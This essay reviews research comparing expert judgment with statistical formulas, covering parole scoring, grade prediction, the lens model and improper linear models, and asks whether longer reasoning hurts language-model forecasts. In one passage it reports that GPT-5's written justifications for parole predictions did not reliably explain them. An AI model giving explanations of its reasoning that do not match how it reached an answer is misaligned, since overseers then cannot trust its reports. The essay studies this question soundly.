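# Why deliberation can degrade prediction, and what that implies for reasoning models

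## What is being compared, and how predictions are scored

Since the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists have compared experts' predictions about individual cases with those of simple formulas given the same facts. The formulas have mostly predicted as well as the experts or better. A smaller group of experiments found that people sometimes predict worse after thinking harder. Both results are relevant to reasoning models, a recent kind of language model that generates a long stretch of reasoning before it answers, because users generally expect more reasoning to produce a better answer. Evidence from mathematics and programming strongly supports that expectation, but it needs to be tested separately for predictions about uncertain events, and the older research on people can't replace that test.

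### One parolee, predicted three ways

Consider a prisoner who comes up for parole. Will he reoffend if the board lets him go?

Clinical judgment means combining the facts of a case in one's head to reach a prediction. The term comes from clinical psychology, but it also covers predictions made this way by loan officers and admissions committees. Parole interviewers in Pennsylvania used clinical judgment in 1977 and 1978. An interviewer had reports from the prison staff and a case analyst, met the prisoner, and rated such things as his risk of future crime on a four- or five-point scale. The parole board then followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993, *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*).

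The federal parole system used a points formula called the salient factor score, which is set out in the U.S. Parole Commission's *Paroling policy guidelines* (2013). Suppose our prisoner was 30 when he committed a robbery. He had two earlier convictions and one earlier prison term, had left prison eighteen months before, and was still on parole. He gets 1 point for having two convictions, where a clean record would get 3. He gets 1 more for having only one earlier term of more than thirty days, and 3 for being 26 or older with no more than three such terms. He gets no points for recent freedom because he had been out for less than three years, none for status because he was on parole, and none for age because he was under 41. His total is 5 out of 10, which puts him in the "fair" band. The customary time in prison for a robbery is then 48 to 60 months, compared with 24 to 36 for someone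 in the "very good" band.

Each fact that goes into the total is a cue, a piece of information used to predict an outcome. The formula is a statistical rule, which means it always turns the same facts into the same prediction. Using such rules is also called mechanical or actuarial prediction. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces their use in parole back to the sociologist Ernest Burgess in the 1920s. The Commission's guidelines let "clinical evaluation of risk" override the score where circumstances warrant.

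An expert and a formula should both start from the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in the relevant group. The Pennsylvania board counted about 25% of its parolees as failures within a year, so someone who knew only that a man was one of these parolees should have put his chance of failure at about 25%.

Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can now answer the same question. In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) gave seven of them the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked for each person's risk of rearrest. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had not been trained on arrest outcomes, predicted better than a statistical model the researchers had trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables.

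Before answering, reasoning models such as GPT-5 produce a chain of thought, which *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) defines as a series of intermediate steps on the way to the final output. Older language models will also write out steps if a user asks them to, but reasoning models are trained to do it at length. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method. Developers first train the model on example solutions, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to answers that a program could verify. This method works well for arithmetic and code, but less well for parole forecasts, because one man's later arrest does not show whether 30% or 60% was the right probability.

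Users can often choose how much of this reasoning text a model writes. That setting, or a cap on the text's length, is called reasoning effort. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, ran GPT-5.4 at medium effort and used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at high effort to judge GPT-5.4's work.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

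Suppose someone says that deliberation hurts prediction. They could mean any of the following:

- Formulas beat judges. Given the same facts, a statistical rule predicts at least as well as clinical judgment, and often better.
- More thought makes a judge worse. A person who deliberates longer over a prediction gets it wrong more often, or by more.
- More reasoning makes a model worse. A language model predicts less well when it generates a longer chain of thought.

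Most of the famous evidence concerns only the claim about formulas. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, compare two ways of combining data. In one, a person relies on "informal contemplation", perhaps with some discussion among colleagues. In the other, an equation or similar procedure combines the data. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a large review of such studies by Grove, Zald and colleagues, also compares techniques for combining data. Contemplation counts as clinical whether it lasts two minutes or two weeks. The design does not vary the amount of thought, so the results cannot show what effect more or less thought would have.

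The claim that a formula predicts better than a judge and the claim that thinking longer makes the judge worse can each be true without the other. Suppose a formula predicts 80% of cases correctly. One judge gets 65% right after a minute's thought and 72% after an hour, so thinking longer helped her, but the formula still beats her. Another judge gets 85% of the same cases right at first glance and 82% after an hour, so thinking longer hurt him, but he still beats the formula.

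Generalizing from people to models is no safer. Long deliberation may harm human forecasters because they tire, or because they talk themselves into the reasons that are easiest to put into words, but we don't yet know whether language models have anything corresponding to either. It is also unclear whether a model should be grouped with formulas or with human judgment. It fits Recht's definition of a mechanical rule, which is any well-defined, step-by-step process that a computer can carry out. But it reads free text, uses general knowledge, and usually gives somewhat different answers to the same question asked twice, so it looks more like the parole interviewer. Seventy years of evidence favoring formulas therefore can't count for or against a language model just because of how we label it.

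### Scoring a prediction

"Worse" also needs a definition, because the common scores measure different things and can disagree about the same set of forecasts.

Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that turn out right. An accuracy figure means little without the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs. In Pennsylvania, about 75% of parolees succeeded, so predicting success for every parolee would have been about 75% accurate, but it would not have helped a board tell one parolee from another.

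Correlation with the outcome measures how closely predictions and results rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. The best of the Pennsylvania interviewers' ratings correlated .06 with what parolees went on to do. A formula with three cues (type of offense, number of convictions, and violations of prison rules in the last year) reached .22, which Dawes and colleagues call very modest. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for, which is about 5% for the formula and well under 1% for the interviewers. The test largely leaves out the prisoners whom the interviewers thought most dangerous, which tends to lower the interviewers' correlation. Only released people can violate parole, and the board released about 85% of the people it decided on, nearly always on the interviewers' advice.

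Correlation ignores the level of the predictions. A forecaster who puts every risk twenty percentage points too high has the same correlation as one who gets the level right. The area under the curve, a measure common in criminology and medicine, also ignores level. It is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffended as riskier than a randomly chosen person who did not. Ranking by coin toss would give 0.5. *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* (Maxfield, Harer and colleagues, 2005) reports 0.73 for the salient factor score, using a sample of federal offenders followed for two years. A score with that result is useful for ranking prisoners, but the 0.73 can't be used to work out how likely a prisoner with a score of 5 is to reoffend.

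When the outcome is a quantity, such as an exam mark, researchers often use root mean square error. They square the error in each prediction, average the squares and take the square root. Errors of 2, 2, 2 and 6 marks average 3 marks, but their root mean square error is about 3.5 because squaring gives the largest error more weight.

The Brier score applies the same idea to probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

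Suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, each estimate the chance that five parolees will reoffend.

| Parolee | Reoffended? | Ada's forecast | Ada's squared gap | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes (1) | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 2 | No (0) | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 3 | No (0) | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 4 | Yes (1) | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
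| 5 | No (0) | 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.1825 | | 0.168 |

If any prediction above 0.5 counts as a "yes", Ada is right about four of the five parolees and Ben about three. Ben still has the better Brier score, but only because Ada was overconfident. Nearly all of her total comes from parolee 5, about whom she was almost certain and wrong. If she had said 0.80 wherever she said 0.95, and 0.20 wherever she said 0.05, her yes-or-no calls would have been the same and her score would have dropped to 0.160, which is better than Ben's.

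Her fault is one of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 70%, the event happens about 70% of the time. Five forecasts are far too few to judge anyone's calibration, and real tests need hundreds. Good calibration is also not enough to make forecasts useful. Someone who gave every Pennsylvania parolee a 25% chance of failing would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but would not have helped the board tell which parolees were more likely to fail.

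One might object that a probability for a single person makes no sense in the first place. The psychologist Gordon Allport did so in 1942, in a passage that Recht quotes. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, Allport argued, it does not follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance, since he is either certain to reoffend or certain not to. The Brier score gets around the difficulty by never grading a forecast alone. Take all the people who look identical on the available facts, and let *q* be the share of them who reoffend. A forecaster who gives each of them the probability *p* gets an average score of

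*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The term *q*(1 − *q*) is uncertainty that nobody can remove with those facts. The term (*p* − *q*)² is the forecaster's error, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster therefore scores best on average by stating the group's true frequency. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules. If the true rate is 25%, a forecast of 25% has an average score (lower is better) of 0.1875, and a forecast of 60% has an average score of 0.31. Recht concludes that once everybody agrees to grade by averages, the ideal prediction is a statistic by construction, so it should surprise no one that statistical methods do well.

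### Which evidence bears on which claim

Researchers compare experts with formulas by having both predict the same cases and scoring the results. Dawes and colleagues repeat two rules from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book. The expert and the formula should have exactly the same data, and the formula's accuracy must be shown not to depend on chance features of the sample used to build it, for instance by testing it on new cases. Researchers have often broken the first rule, usually by giving the expert more information. This makes a win for the formula more convincing, but a win for the expert could be due to either her judgment or the extra information. The parole study by Laqueur and Copus has a related problem, because GPT-5 read hearing transcripts while the statistical model used administrative variables. The study is good evidence that a language model can extract useful information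 from a transcript, but it doesn't show which of the two combines the same information better, or whether GPT-5 would have done better or worse with less reasoning.

Testing whether more thought makes a judge worse requires varying the amount of thought while holding everything else fixed. The experiment should therefore randomly assign people to answer immediately or to deliberate. People spend longer on hard cases, so without random assignment, slow answers would contain more mistakes even if the extra thought helped.

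Field records, such as the results of forecasting tournaments, cover real questions and practiced forecasters, unlike an experiment that gives students a twenty-minute task. If forecasters who deliberate a great deal keep beating those who don't, then the claim that deliberation degrades prediction can't be true in general. But forecasters choose how much to deliberate, and those who deliberate more may also be more intelligent or more motivated. Field records can rarely separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of these differences.

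A clean experiment is easy to run on models. A researcher takes one model and one set of questions, changes only the reasoning effort, and runs each question several times to average out the variation between answers. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one gives weaker evidence, because the two differ in training as well as in the length of what they write. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that a larger reasoning budget can raise a model's confidence without a matching rise in correct answers. The effect appeared in small models, on questions designed as traps, and the paper does not call it a general law. Ada had the same problem, and a researcher who recorded only accuracy would miss it. Many papers now study "overthinking", the name Hu and colleagues give to cases where redundant reasoning lowers performance, but a wrong answer to a puzzle is a different failure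 from a bad probability for an uncertain event.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on that activity. Hu and colleagues describe work in which such probes can detect whether the model's answer is correct. If a probe could identify a forecast before the chain of thought began, that would suggest the model made its decision before writing the text, which might explain why more text adds little. Showing that the text makes forecasts worse would still require a comparison with real outcomes. The model's own explanation is a poor substitute for a probe. Laqueur and Copus found that GPT-5's justifications for its parole predictions did not reliably explain them.

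## Comparisons of experts with formulas on the same cases

The earliest comparison known to Grove and Meehl is the parole study that Burgess published in Illinois in 1928. Burgess went through the files of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three prisons, and noted 21 facts about each man, including his offense, his age and the kind of community he came from. Each fact earned the man one point or none, and his score was the total. At Joliet prison, for instance, a record of regular work earned a point, because 12% of the men with such a record had violated parole, compared with 28% of all Joliet parolees. Having no work record earned nothing, because 44% of those men had violated parole.

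Recht reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points violated parole, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

Prison psychiatrists, who had access to the same 21 facts, also predicted how the men would do. Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, gives results for two psychiatrists, though Grove and Meehl later wrote that there were three. Pollock reproduces Meehl's passage in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The Joliet results show why Recht's figures for Burgess's points differ from Meehl's. Meehl's figures match a rule that predicts failure for anyone with six points or fewer, and Recht's match the same rule with a cutoff of nine.

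| Who or what predicted | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| One psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Another psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Points, failure at six or fewer | 76% | 69% |
| Points, failure at nine or fewer | 86% | 51% |

With the line at nine, the points did at least as well as both psychiatrists in both columns. The psychiatrists had the advantage of making no prediction when they called a case doubtful, while the points covered every man. Still, the formula did only modestly better than predicting success for everybody. With the line at six, it was correct for roughly 76% of the Joliet men, compared with about 72%. Burgess had also used the men's own outcomes to decide which facts earned points, so he was partly testing the formula on the data used to build it. Grove and Meehl consider the resulting inflation negligible because the sample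 was large and Burgess didn't try to optimize the weights.

### Students, counselors and Meehl's count

A fairer test of a formula uses people whose data were not used to build it. Sarbin ran one at the University of Minnesota with 162 students who entered in the fall of 1939. A clerk predicted each student's first-quarter grades by putting the student's high school rank and college aptitude score into an equation built on an earlier group of students. Five counselors, four of them with doctorates, predicted the same grades. They had the same two numbers, plus further test scores, an interest inventory, a personality inventory, an eight-page form filled out by the student, notes from a preliminary interview, and their own interview with the student.

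For the 89 women, the counselors' predictions correlated .69 with actual grades and the clerk's correlated .70. For the 73 men, the correlations were .35 and .45. In his book, Meehl treated the two methods as not significantly different, but Grove and Meehl later called the gap for men significant. With so few men, the earlier reading seems safer. Either way, the counselors had an interview and much more material, yet they did not predict grades better than a clerk using two numbers.

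Other studies in the book had similar results. Melton had fourteen counselors predict the first-year grades of 543 freshmen, right after interviewing each one for 45 minutes to an hour. A two-variable equation had a smaller average error than the counselors. Eleven counselors were less accurate than the equation, and the other three were more accurate, but not by a statistically significant margin. At Harvard in 1936, three members of the freshman dean's office and a formula predicted grades for 100 students. All four sets of predictions correlated with grades in the .60s, and the formula's correlation was the second highest.

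One smaller study in the book isolates the step of combining the facts. Skilled readers of case records rated several fairly complex features of each client from a first interview. A crude index that added up these ratings correlated .52 with the client's later progress in 47 new cases. The same readers' overall predictions from the same interviews were no better than chance. The readers evidently recognized relevant features but failed to use that information well when forming an overall judgment.

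Meehl counted between 16 and 20 comparisons, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion are. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. Another researcher soon found a statistical error in the exception, and Grove and Meehl say it should count as a tie. Nearly all the studies were about predicting success in school or training, return to crime, or recovery from severe mental illness, and in 1954 Meehl did not think they yet justified Sarbin's sweeping generalization.

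### The later reviews

Grove, Zald and colleagues published the largest review in 2000, four years after Grove and Meehl described its methods and main results. The review covers 136 studies of health or human behavior, with 617 comparisons between a human prediction and a mechanical one. The reviewers took the median difference within each study and counted the study as a win for one side only if the gap was about as large as 60% versus 50% correct, or a correlation of .57 versus .50.

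By that standard, 64 studies favored the formula, 64 were ties and 8 favored the expert. (Recht's percentages for the published version imply 63, 65 and 8.) On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They seldom lost, but they won only about half the time, so it is wrong to say that formulas nearly always beat experts.

The reviewers required the expert and the formula to make predictions about the same people. Both also had to have the same information, or one's information had to be a subset of the other's. In most of the studies the expert had everything the formula had and more, and the formula never had more than the expert. Ties are therefore hard to interpret, because the expert may have needed the extra information just to match the formula. Grove and Meehl argue that ties should go to the formula because it is usually cheaper. Lower cost is a good reason for a clinic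 to use a formula, but it isn't evidence that the formula predicts better.

The reviewers left out studies that reported only that the two methods did not differ significantly, without giving accuracy figures. Most of those would presumably have been ties, so leaving them out probably raised the share of comparisons in the review that formulas won.

Grove and Meehl had hoped that the eight studies in which experts beat formulas would point to some field where experts do especially well. They found no feature common to the eight, and attributed the results to chance and the experts' extra information. That explanation is plausible for 8 studies out of 136, but it doesn't prove that no such field exists.

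Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) looked only at mental health practitioners, using 67 studies from 56 years of research. In their strictest set of 48 comparisons, formulas were 13% more accurate than clinicians. Recht reports that 52% of those comparisons favored the formula, 38% were about even, and 10% favored the clinician. The two reviews cover some of the same old studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data.

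*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and admissions. The experts generally knew the job and the organization, and in many cases they had more information about the applicant than the formula did. The reviewers chose comparisons in which the experts and the formula had information as similar as possible. With one partial exception, the formula used nothing the experts lacked.

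They also corrected for the inflated accuracy of equations tested on the people used to fit them, in two ways. One estimate applies when an organization keeps refining its weights as data come in. The stricter one applies when it fits the weights once and uses them on new applicants.

| Outcome | Experts' correlation | Formula, weights refined over time | Formula, weights fitted once |
|---|---|---|---|
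| Job performance | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Advancement at work | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| College or graduate grades | .48 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic outcomes | .46 | .47 | .46 |

The formula's advantage is large for job performance. It accounts for about 19% of the variation in performance (the squared correlation), while the experts account for about 8%. For advancement and for academic outcomes other than grades, the formula's advantage disappears under the stricter correction. The training figures come from only two samples totaling 188 people, so they could easily change. The experts did better in one individual sample, a 1964 study of 38 graduate students in which faculty ratings correlated .74 with later achievement and a formula .54.

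It is unclear whether the formulas' advantage has lasted into the 2020s. Recht wrote in 2025 that seventy years of studies had backed Meehl up, but the two reviews he cites for this date from 2000 and 2006, and he adds no new comparisons. The search by Kuncel and colleagues ended in 2008. The recent parole study by Laqueur and Copus compared a language model with a statistical model, so it doesn't settle the question either.

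Whether formulas still beat experts probably depends on the formula. Recht points out that statistical rules lose accuracy as the population changes, and that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades after they have stopped working well. A formula that beat the experts of 1990 might lose to today's experts if nobody has updated it. But people presumably combine facts in their heads much as they did in 1990, and a well-maintained formula now draws on far more data. Formulas that are kept up to date probably still have the advantage, though this is an inference from old studies rather than a recent finding.

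### Were the comparisons fair?

Meehl himself raised the possibility that the clinicians were not very good. One study in his review relied on a Bavarian physician but did not describe the physician's qualifications. Only five of the studies scored clinicians individually, so the averages in the others could have hidden an excellent clinician among mediocre ones.

Later evidence resolves part of this. The judges in the 136 studies ranged from people with no experience to specialists with many years of it, and Grove and Meehl found that neither experience nor training made much difference to how well they did against the formula. The argument about rare brilliant individuals is harder to settle. Someone will come first in any group of fourteen counselors, partly by luck, so picking that person out afterward proves little. Researchers would have to identify the best counselors on one set of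 cases and test them on another. Meehl said that such a study was needed, but his 16 to 20 comparisons did not include one.

A second complaint is that some formulas were tested on the data they were fitted to. Meehl conceded that this had happened in some of the studies he reviewed. But he noted that only seven of the studies with several variables had used efficiently fitted weights. In the other eight, researchers had chosen the weights by judgment or some other rough method, which probably made the formulas less accurate. Sarbin and Melton both used weights derived from data on earlier students. The corrections by Kuncel and colleagues suggest that the complaint is valid for some outcomes, but the formulas keep most of their advantage in predicting job performance and grades.

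Sometimes the experts who made the predictions also helped judge the outcomes. Wittman (1941) studied 343 patients with schizophrenia who received electroshock therapy. Psychiatric staff predicted each patient's response at a conference before treatment, and staff rated the result at a meeting afterward. Anyone at that meeting who remembered the prediction might have leaned toward it, which should have favored the psychiatrists. A 30-item scale was still much more accurate. It was right for about 90% of the 56 patients who went into remission, compared with about 52% for the psychiatrists. For the 139 who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%.

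Many items on Wittman's scale were psychiatric impressions, some of them quite speculative, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Psychiatrists therefore still supplied much of the information. Fixed weights, chosen in light of earlier studies, replaced their judgment only in combining the 30 items into one prediction.

The most serious challenge comes from medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) examined 46 comparisons across 13 conditions. Unlike most earlier reviews, it separated missed diagnoses, which send sick people home, from false positives, which send healthy people for more tests or treatment.

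In 36 of the comparisons, doctors and rules missed a similar proportion of diagnoses, and in nine of these the rule had the advantage of clearing more people of disease. In eight comparisons the rule missed more diagnoses than the doctors, and in only two of those did it compensate with fewer false positives. In the remaining two the rule missed fewer diagnoses but labeled more people as ill, so no rule did better on both counts. Sanders and colleagues conclude that diagnostic rules are rarely superior to doctors, and that the differences probably arise because doctors and rules use different thresholds for calling someone ill.

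In Burgess's point system, moving the cutoff between predicted failure and predicted success from six points to nine lowered the accuracy of failure predictions from 69% to 51% and raised the accuracy of success predictions from 76% to 86%, although every man kept the same score. If a doctor and a rule distinguish sick people from healthy ones equally well, but the doctor is more cautious, counting correct answers can make either look better.

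Different thresholds can't explain every case in which formulas beat experts, though. The counselors in Sarbin's study placed students on an eight-point scale, and he correlated those predictions with grades, so no threshold between success and failure was needed. Most of the hiring comparisons also used ratings. The review of diagnostic rules is better read as a limit on the general result. Doctors who see a patient in person may do as well as a short checklist, and the right choice then depends on which kind of error is worse.

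### The professor with the broken leg

Many people who accept these results still want an expert to check the formula's answer and overrule it when something unusual turns up. Meehl took this idea seriously and came up with the standard example of it. In Grove and Meehl's version, an equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night, but a researcher then learns that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone sensible would ignore the equation's answer, because it doesn't take broken legs into account.

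A case with a rare, decisive fact that the formula does not contain is now called a broken-leg case. Such cases matter even though each one is rare, because there are many different rare facts and together they could affect a sizable share of people.

Most facts that look like broken legs are much less decisive. Anyone can see a hip cast and knows how it would affect a person's ability to walk to a theater. A parole board member who decides that a prisoner has had a change of heart may be wrong about the change, and even if she is right, its effect on his future conduct is uncertain. Each doubt makes it less likely that she should overrule the formula.

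An expert who reverses some of a formula's answers to yes-or-no questions improves accuracy only if more than half of the reversals are right, because each one either corrects a mistake or creates one. Suppose the formula is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and the expert reverses 100 of its answers. If 35 of those 100 answers were wrong, the expert corrects 35 and spoils 65. That leaves 770 right answers, so accuracy falls from 80% to 77%.

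In general, if the formula's accuracy is *a*, the expert reverses a share *r* of all cases, and the formula was wrong in a share *w* of the reversed cases, then

accuracy after reversals = *a* + *r*(2*w* − 1).

Reversals raise accuracy only when *w* is above one half, which is hard to achieve when the formula is good. The formula in the example is wrong in 20% of all cases, so an expert who reversed its answers at random would be correcting an error in about 20% of her reversals, and accuracy would drop to 74%. The expert who finds it wrong in 35% of her reversals has real skill at spotting its mistakes, but she still lowers accuracy. To break even, she would have to find cases where the formula fails two and a half times as often as usual. If the formula were right only 60% of the time, she would need cases where it fails 1.25 times as often as usual.

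She may also find it hard to notice the harm. The 35 corrections are memorable, and Grove and Meehl argue that clinicians dwell on the mistakes they could have prevented and forget the right answers they would have overturned. The calculation assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If missing a suicidal patient is nine times as bad as watching a safe one, then changing a "safe" answer to "at risk" is worthwhile whenever the formula has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

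Grove and Meehl use the same arithmetic to argue that clinicians' overrides usually fail. An expert and a formula have the same success rate on the cases where they agree, so their overall accuracy can differ only because of the cases where they disagree. If the expert were right in most of those, she would be more accurate overall. Experts rarely are, so they can't usually be right in most of their disagreements. In the many studies that ended in a tie, they must have been right in roughly half of the disagreements.

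This is limited evidence, as Grove and Meehl acknowledge. In most of these studies, experts made their own predictions rather than deciding when to overrule a formula. They often disagreed with the formula only because they weighted the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. Even if their genuine broken-leg judgments were excellent, these other disagreements could hide it.

Suppose an expert disagrees with the formula in 100 of the 1,000 cases. Ten are broken-leg cases, and she is right about nine of them. The other 90 disagreements come from her inconsistent weighting, and she is right about 30. Her overall accuracy is then 77.8%, which is worse than the formula's 80%. If she followed the formula everywhere except in the ten broken-leg cases, she would reach 80.8%. If she instead ignored broken legs but kept weighting inconsistently, she would fall to 77%.

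Grove and Meehl therefore suggest that clinicians who know their own record should overrule the formula only occasionally, when the special fact is clear-cut. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this. Among the older experiments, Melton's comes closest to doing so. Counselors who knew the equation's prediction before making their own tended to be less accurate than the equation, although the difference was only borderline significant. Counselors who predicted poorly improved to about the level of the good ones when they could use the equation's table. So having the formula's answer helped them, but their own additions to it probably did not.

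### Time spent thinking

None of these comparisons varied how long the expert thought, so they don't show whether deliberation helped or hurt. Melton's counselors predicted immediately after an interview of up to an hour. Some of the judges in the hiring studies settled their ratings in group discussions, and Grove and Meehl had seen clinicians spend between 10 and 40 minutes on a single personality test. Comparing these judges by the time they took wouldn't reveal the effect of deliberation, because they were different people predicting different things from different information.

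## Why a simple weighted sum is hard to beat

Many of the formulas in these comparisons were linear rules, which multiply each cue by a weight and add up the results. A trained person, unlike a linear rule, can notice when two facts mean something different together than they do apart, but this flexibility rarely makes predictions more accurate. Psychologists study why using the lens model equation, which splits a judge's accuracy into parts. These parts also help in thinking about deliberation, because longer thought could improve one while damaging another.

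### The lens model equation

Suppose an admissions officer predicts students' first-year grades from three cues: a test score, school grades and weekly hours of study. Once the real grades are in, a researcher can fit two linear rules to the same cues. One has the weights that best predict the real grades. The other has the weights that best predict the officer's own predictions, and psychologists call it a model of the judge. The officer's accuracy is then

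*r* = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Every symbol is a correlation:

- *r* is the correlation between the officer's predictions and the real grades, which is her accuracy.
- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the best linear rule's predictions and the real grades. No weighted sum of these cues can do better.
- *R*ₛ is the correlation between the officer's predictions and those of the model of her. It is high when she sticks closely to one set of weights.
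- *G* is the correlation between the predictions of the two linear rules. It is high when her weights do much the same job as the best ones.
- *C* is the correlation between two sets of leftovers: what the best linear rule misses in the real grades, and what the model of the officer misses in her predictions. It is positive when she departs from her usual weights for good reasons, for example because she has spotted a broken-leg case.

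If *G* = 0.9, *R*ₑ = 0.7, *R*ₛ = 0.75 and *C* = 0, the officer achieves 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.47. The model of her applies the same weights every time, so its *R*ₛ is 1 and it achieves 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The best linear rule achieves 0.70. The officer therefore loses 0.07 because her weights are slightly off, and another 0.16 because she applies them inconsistently.

She could make up the loss if her departures from the model were well judged. With these values, the second half of the equation is about 0.472 × *C*, which must exceed the 0.1575 gap between her and her model. So she beats the model only if *C* is above about 0.33, and the best linear rule only if *C* is above about 0.48. Both values are hard to reach because her departures include lapses of attention as well as real insights, and the lapses weaken the correlation.

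Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these quantities for 259 prediction tasks from 78 papers. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), counts 249 tasks.) The averages were:

| | All tasks | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy, *r* | .55 | .56 | .49 |
| Match of weights, *G* | .81 | .83 | .68 |
| Best linear rule, *R*ₑ | .79 | .81 | .74 |
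| Consistency, *R*ₛ | .80 | .79 | .83 |
| Leftovers, *C* | .05 | .03 | .17 |
| Model of the judge, *G* · *R*ₑ | .64 | .67 | .51 |

Replacing a novice with a model of the novice raised accuracy by about .11 on average, but the gain for experts was only about .01. Experts' departures from their own weights had some value. Their average *C* was .17, and with their other averages unchanged, a *C* of about .23 would have made them as accurate as their models. The overall average *C* of .05 probably understates how much such departures can help, since Karelaia and Hogarth set *C* to zero for many experiments that did not report it. Most of the tasks were also laboratory exercises, often with only two or three cues.

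The experts did worst on *G*. Their weights lost them about a third of the accuracy that a linear rule could reach, and their inconsistency lost them about a sixth. These figures are somewhat uncertain because there were only 27 expert tasks, and a researcher with many cues and few cases can't estimate either set of weights well, which lowers *G*. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also argues that earlier reviews of this kind did not properly correct for measurement error. Still, the results give little support to the popular view that experts know the right weights and merely apply them inconsistently.

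### Replacing judges with models of themselves

Replacing a judge with a model of that judge seems odd, since the model contains only information the judge supplied. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, to rate 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, where the other possible diagnosis was neurosis. Clinicians believed that the pattern of scores mattered much more than any weighted sum of them, so the task should have suited human judgment.

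Goldberg fitted a linear model to each psychologist's ratings without using the patients' diagnoses, then compared the ratings and the model's predictions with the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's predictions had a correlation of .31. The model was more accurate than the psychologist it was fitted to in 25 of 29 cases. When he built each model from about 86 patients and tested it on the other 775, the models were more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

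The gain is reliable but small because a model of the judge removes the judge's inconsistency but keeps the poor weights and leaves out the useful departures from them. In the equation, the best linear rule reached .46. The typical psychologist's weights (*G* = .68) lower this to about .31, and the typical consistency (*R*ₛ = .77) lowers it further to about .24. Useful departures from the weights (*C* = .08) raise it to about .28.

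Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better. The average correlated .35 with the diagnoses, and a model of that average did slightly worse, at .33. Averaging cancels much of the scatter in their ratings but keeps any insight the psychologists share, which would explain why the model didn't improve on it. However, averaging requires every psychologist to rate every patient.

How well a linear model of a judge predicts depends partly on whether someone has first put the cues in a sensible form. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to pick which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios. On average, the officers were right about 74% of the firms, and linear models of their judgments were right about 72%. But when Goldberg rescaled some badly skewed ratios and reanalyzed the data, 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on.

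### Weights that nobody fitted

If a judge's imperfect weights work better once a formula applies them, perhaps the exact weights don't matter much. Dawes (1979) pursued this idea in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. An improper linear model is a linear rule whose weights are not fitted to outcomes. The weights might come from a model of the judge, be equal, or even be random. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan built 10,000 random rules for each of five datasets. They put all the cues on a common scale and set the direction of each so that a higher value should mean a higher outcome, then randomized only the sizes of the weights.

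| What was predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
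| Value of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

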